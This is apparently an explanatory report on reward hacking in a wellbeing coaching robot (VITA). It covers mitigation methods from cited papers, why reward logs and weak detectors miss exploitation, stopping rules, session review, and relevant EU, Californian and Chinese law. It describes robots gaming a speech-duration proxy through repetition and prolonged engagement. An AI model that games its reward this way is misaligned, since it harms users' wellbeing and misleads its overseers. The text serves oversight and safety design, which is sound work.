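Something similar could happen over a coaching programme. Suppose a trusted coach has a 2% chance on each turn of bringing up a quarrel that the coachee then can't stop talking about, and the robot's chance is 6%. They behave almost identically on any single turn, but over 32 turns the chance of this happening is 48% with the coach and 86% with the robot. The two penalties are the same for a system that makes only one choice, like a chatbot trained on single replies, so success with such chatbots is weak evidence about four weeks of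 coaching.

A penalty on situations would also need data on the topic of conversation, which VITA's state left out.

Laidlaw and colleagues also report results for the penalty strength that, of those they tried, did best on the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that designers can't choose the strength this way when the true reward is unknown. They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues' policies still reached some situations that the base policy never did, partly because the network that estimates how unusual a situation is had too little training. Liu, Sun and Zheng instead train the policy against the worst true reward that fits an assumed correlation with the proxy. This improved worst-case results, but designers still have to guess the correlation.

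Opinion on the standard KL penalty has become less favourable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the penalty slows training and may not improve results, and that some recent language models do without it. Ackermann and colleagues instead discourage policies whose reward would change sharply if the model changed slightly, because they argue that an exploitable error often looks like a narrow spike in the reward. This method did better than the KL penalty in their language-model experiments. It would probably do little for speech duration, because longer replies earn more reward everywhere and there is no spike to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues don't claim that their method prevents such errors.

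An older approach, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), treats the reward as uncertain evidence of what the designer wanted, reliable only in the situations the designer had in mind. If the designer of a gold-seeking robot thought only about grass and paths, the reward carries no information about lava, and a cautious robot would go around it. Similarly, if the designers of a coaching robot had only watched a coach discuss pleasant memories, the robot would be cautious about seeking 90-second replies about quarrels. The method needs a list of what the designers might have wanted, which is hard to write for wellbeing. Penalties for departing from a trusted policy don't require such a list and have since become far more common.

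### Monitoring and stopping

The robot's own reward log is a poor way to detect problems. Suppose 60% of replies are long enough to count as successes, but a tenth of those are only repetition, so 54% of all replies are long and useful. Later, 70% of replies count as successes, but three tenths of those are only repetition, so the share of all replies that are long and useful falls to 49%. The log would show an improvement from 60% to 70%.

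*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that this problem is general when language models learn from a fixed automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. The training record can be identical whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong, so an alarm based only on that record must go off equally often in both cases. For the same reason, no correction that uses only the record, including a penalty for departing from a trusted policy, can guarantee fewer errors without also losing right answers. In the paper's experiments, checking whether some answers were actually correct and training on the results reduced errors and increased correct answers.

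The nearest equivalent for a coaching team is to compare the trend in speech with the trend in wellbeing. People talk more to a robot as they get used to it, so the team should keep some coachees, perhaps one in five, on a fixed policy for comparison. If, after a month, replies have lengthened by 15 seconds more in the adaptive group than in the fixed group, and WHO-5 scores are 4 points lower, the team should stop the learning and return everyone to the fixed policy. It should write this rule down before the launch, because it may be reluctant to stop the learning once usage is rising.

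Designers can sometimes calculate in advance when to stop optimising an imperfect reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski (2023) found that optimising such a reward often helps up to a critical point and then does harm, and derived a method that provably stops in time. The method needs a limit on how far the proxy and the target can differ, which nobody has for speech duration and wellbeing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods for language models that halt training when warning signs appear.

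Each person also needs their own rule, since a group average can hide one person's decline. If someone's WHO-5 score fell sharply, the team could freeze that person's policy and have a human coach call them. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about a quarter of the people who were fine would trigger at least one over six checks. Laban and colleagues argue that wellbeing robots don't always need to adapt, so freezing the policy should do little harm. The unnecessary calls are a bigger drawback, but missing a decline could be much worse.

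A human coach should also review some sessions, with the coachees' consent and without passing anything to their employer. Half of the sample could come from the sessions with the highest rewards, where most signs of a policy exploiting the reward will appear. The other half should be random, since sessions with high rewards won't include a coachee who has gone quiet. The coach can look for repeated complaints, abrupt changes of subject and questions that press someone who has had enough.

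Automatic detectors can help to choose sessions, but a session that a weak detector leaves unflagged may still contain ruptures. VITA's rupture detector flagged nothing in a study where ruptures occurred. Suppose that half of all sessions contain three ruptures and the rest contain none. If a detector catches 53% of ruptures and never raises a false alarm, a session without a flag has only a 9% chance of containing ruptures. If it catches 10%, which may be closer to its performance in a new workplace, the chance is 42%. Before relying on a detector, the team should test it on recordings from the place where it will be used, with ruptures marked by hand.

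Safety messages also need monitoring, since the sleep reminder that Luo and colleagues studied increased late-night use. If a robot suggests stopping and the coachee talks for another minute, the learning procedure will count that minute as a reward for the suggestion. Designers can prevent this by leaving such turns out of the training data.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the rule that bears most directly on a reward like VITA's. Since February 2025, the Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that sold VITA, with its facial valence score, to employers in the EU would probably break the law, and the employees' consent would not create an exception. The European Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding, interpret the medical exception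 narrowly and exclude systems that monitor general wellbeing or stress, so a non-clinical coach for healthy employees could hardly qualify. VITA's study took place in Britain before the ban applied, and the Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires that people know about it. Measuring speech duration is different because it doesn't involve inferring an emotion. A company could comply at work by dropping facial valence and rewarding only speech duration. But in the eight-turn example, the robot would still ask for a new episode every time.

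The Act also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban covers a system's effect as well as its objective, so a company may still be in breach even if it never intended the result. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply to robots. Persuading a severely depressed person to rely on the robot instead of seeking treatment might reach the threshold, but asking for one more happy memory falls far short of it.

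California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. A robot coach that built a relationship over several weeks would probably count. The law exempts some voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce responses likely to stir emotions. Operators must make clear that the system is AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and have a procedure for suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services. VITA's scripted reply to a mention of self-harm would not have met this requirement because it contained no referral. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

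None of these duties concerns the reward, so a robot could maximise speech duration and still comply. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services address design goals. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 that barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. The draft also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave, and it barred services from preventing people from leaving. It covered AI that imitates human personality and communication and interacts emotionally with the public, by voice as well as text. A robot coach on general sale would be covered, but a closed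 trial with 17 employees might not count as a service to the public.

A ban on certain design goals is easier to apply to a company that intends to create dependence than to one that uses a poor proxy for wellbeing. VITA's designers had no such aim. To find out what a robot was learning to do, a regulator would have to examine its reward and its choices as well as the company's stated purpose.
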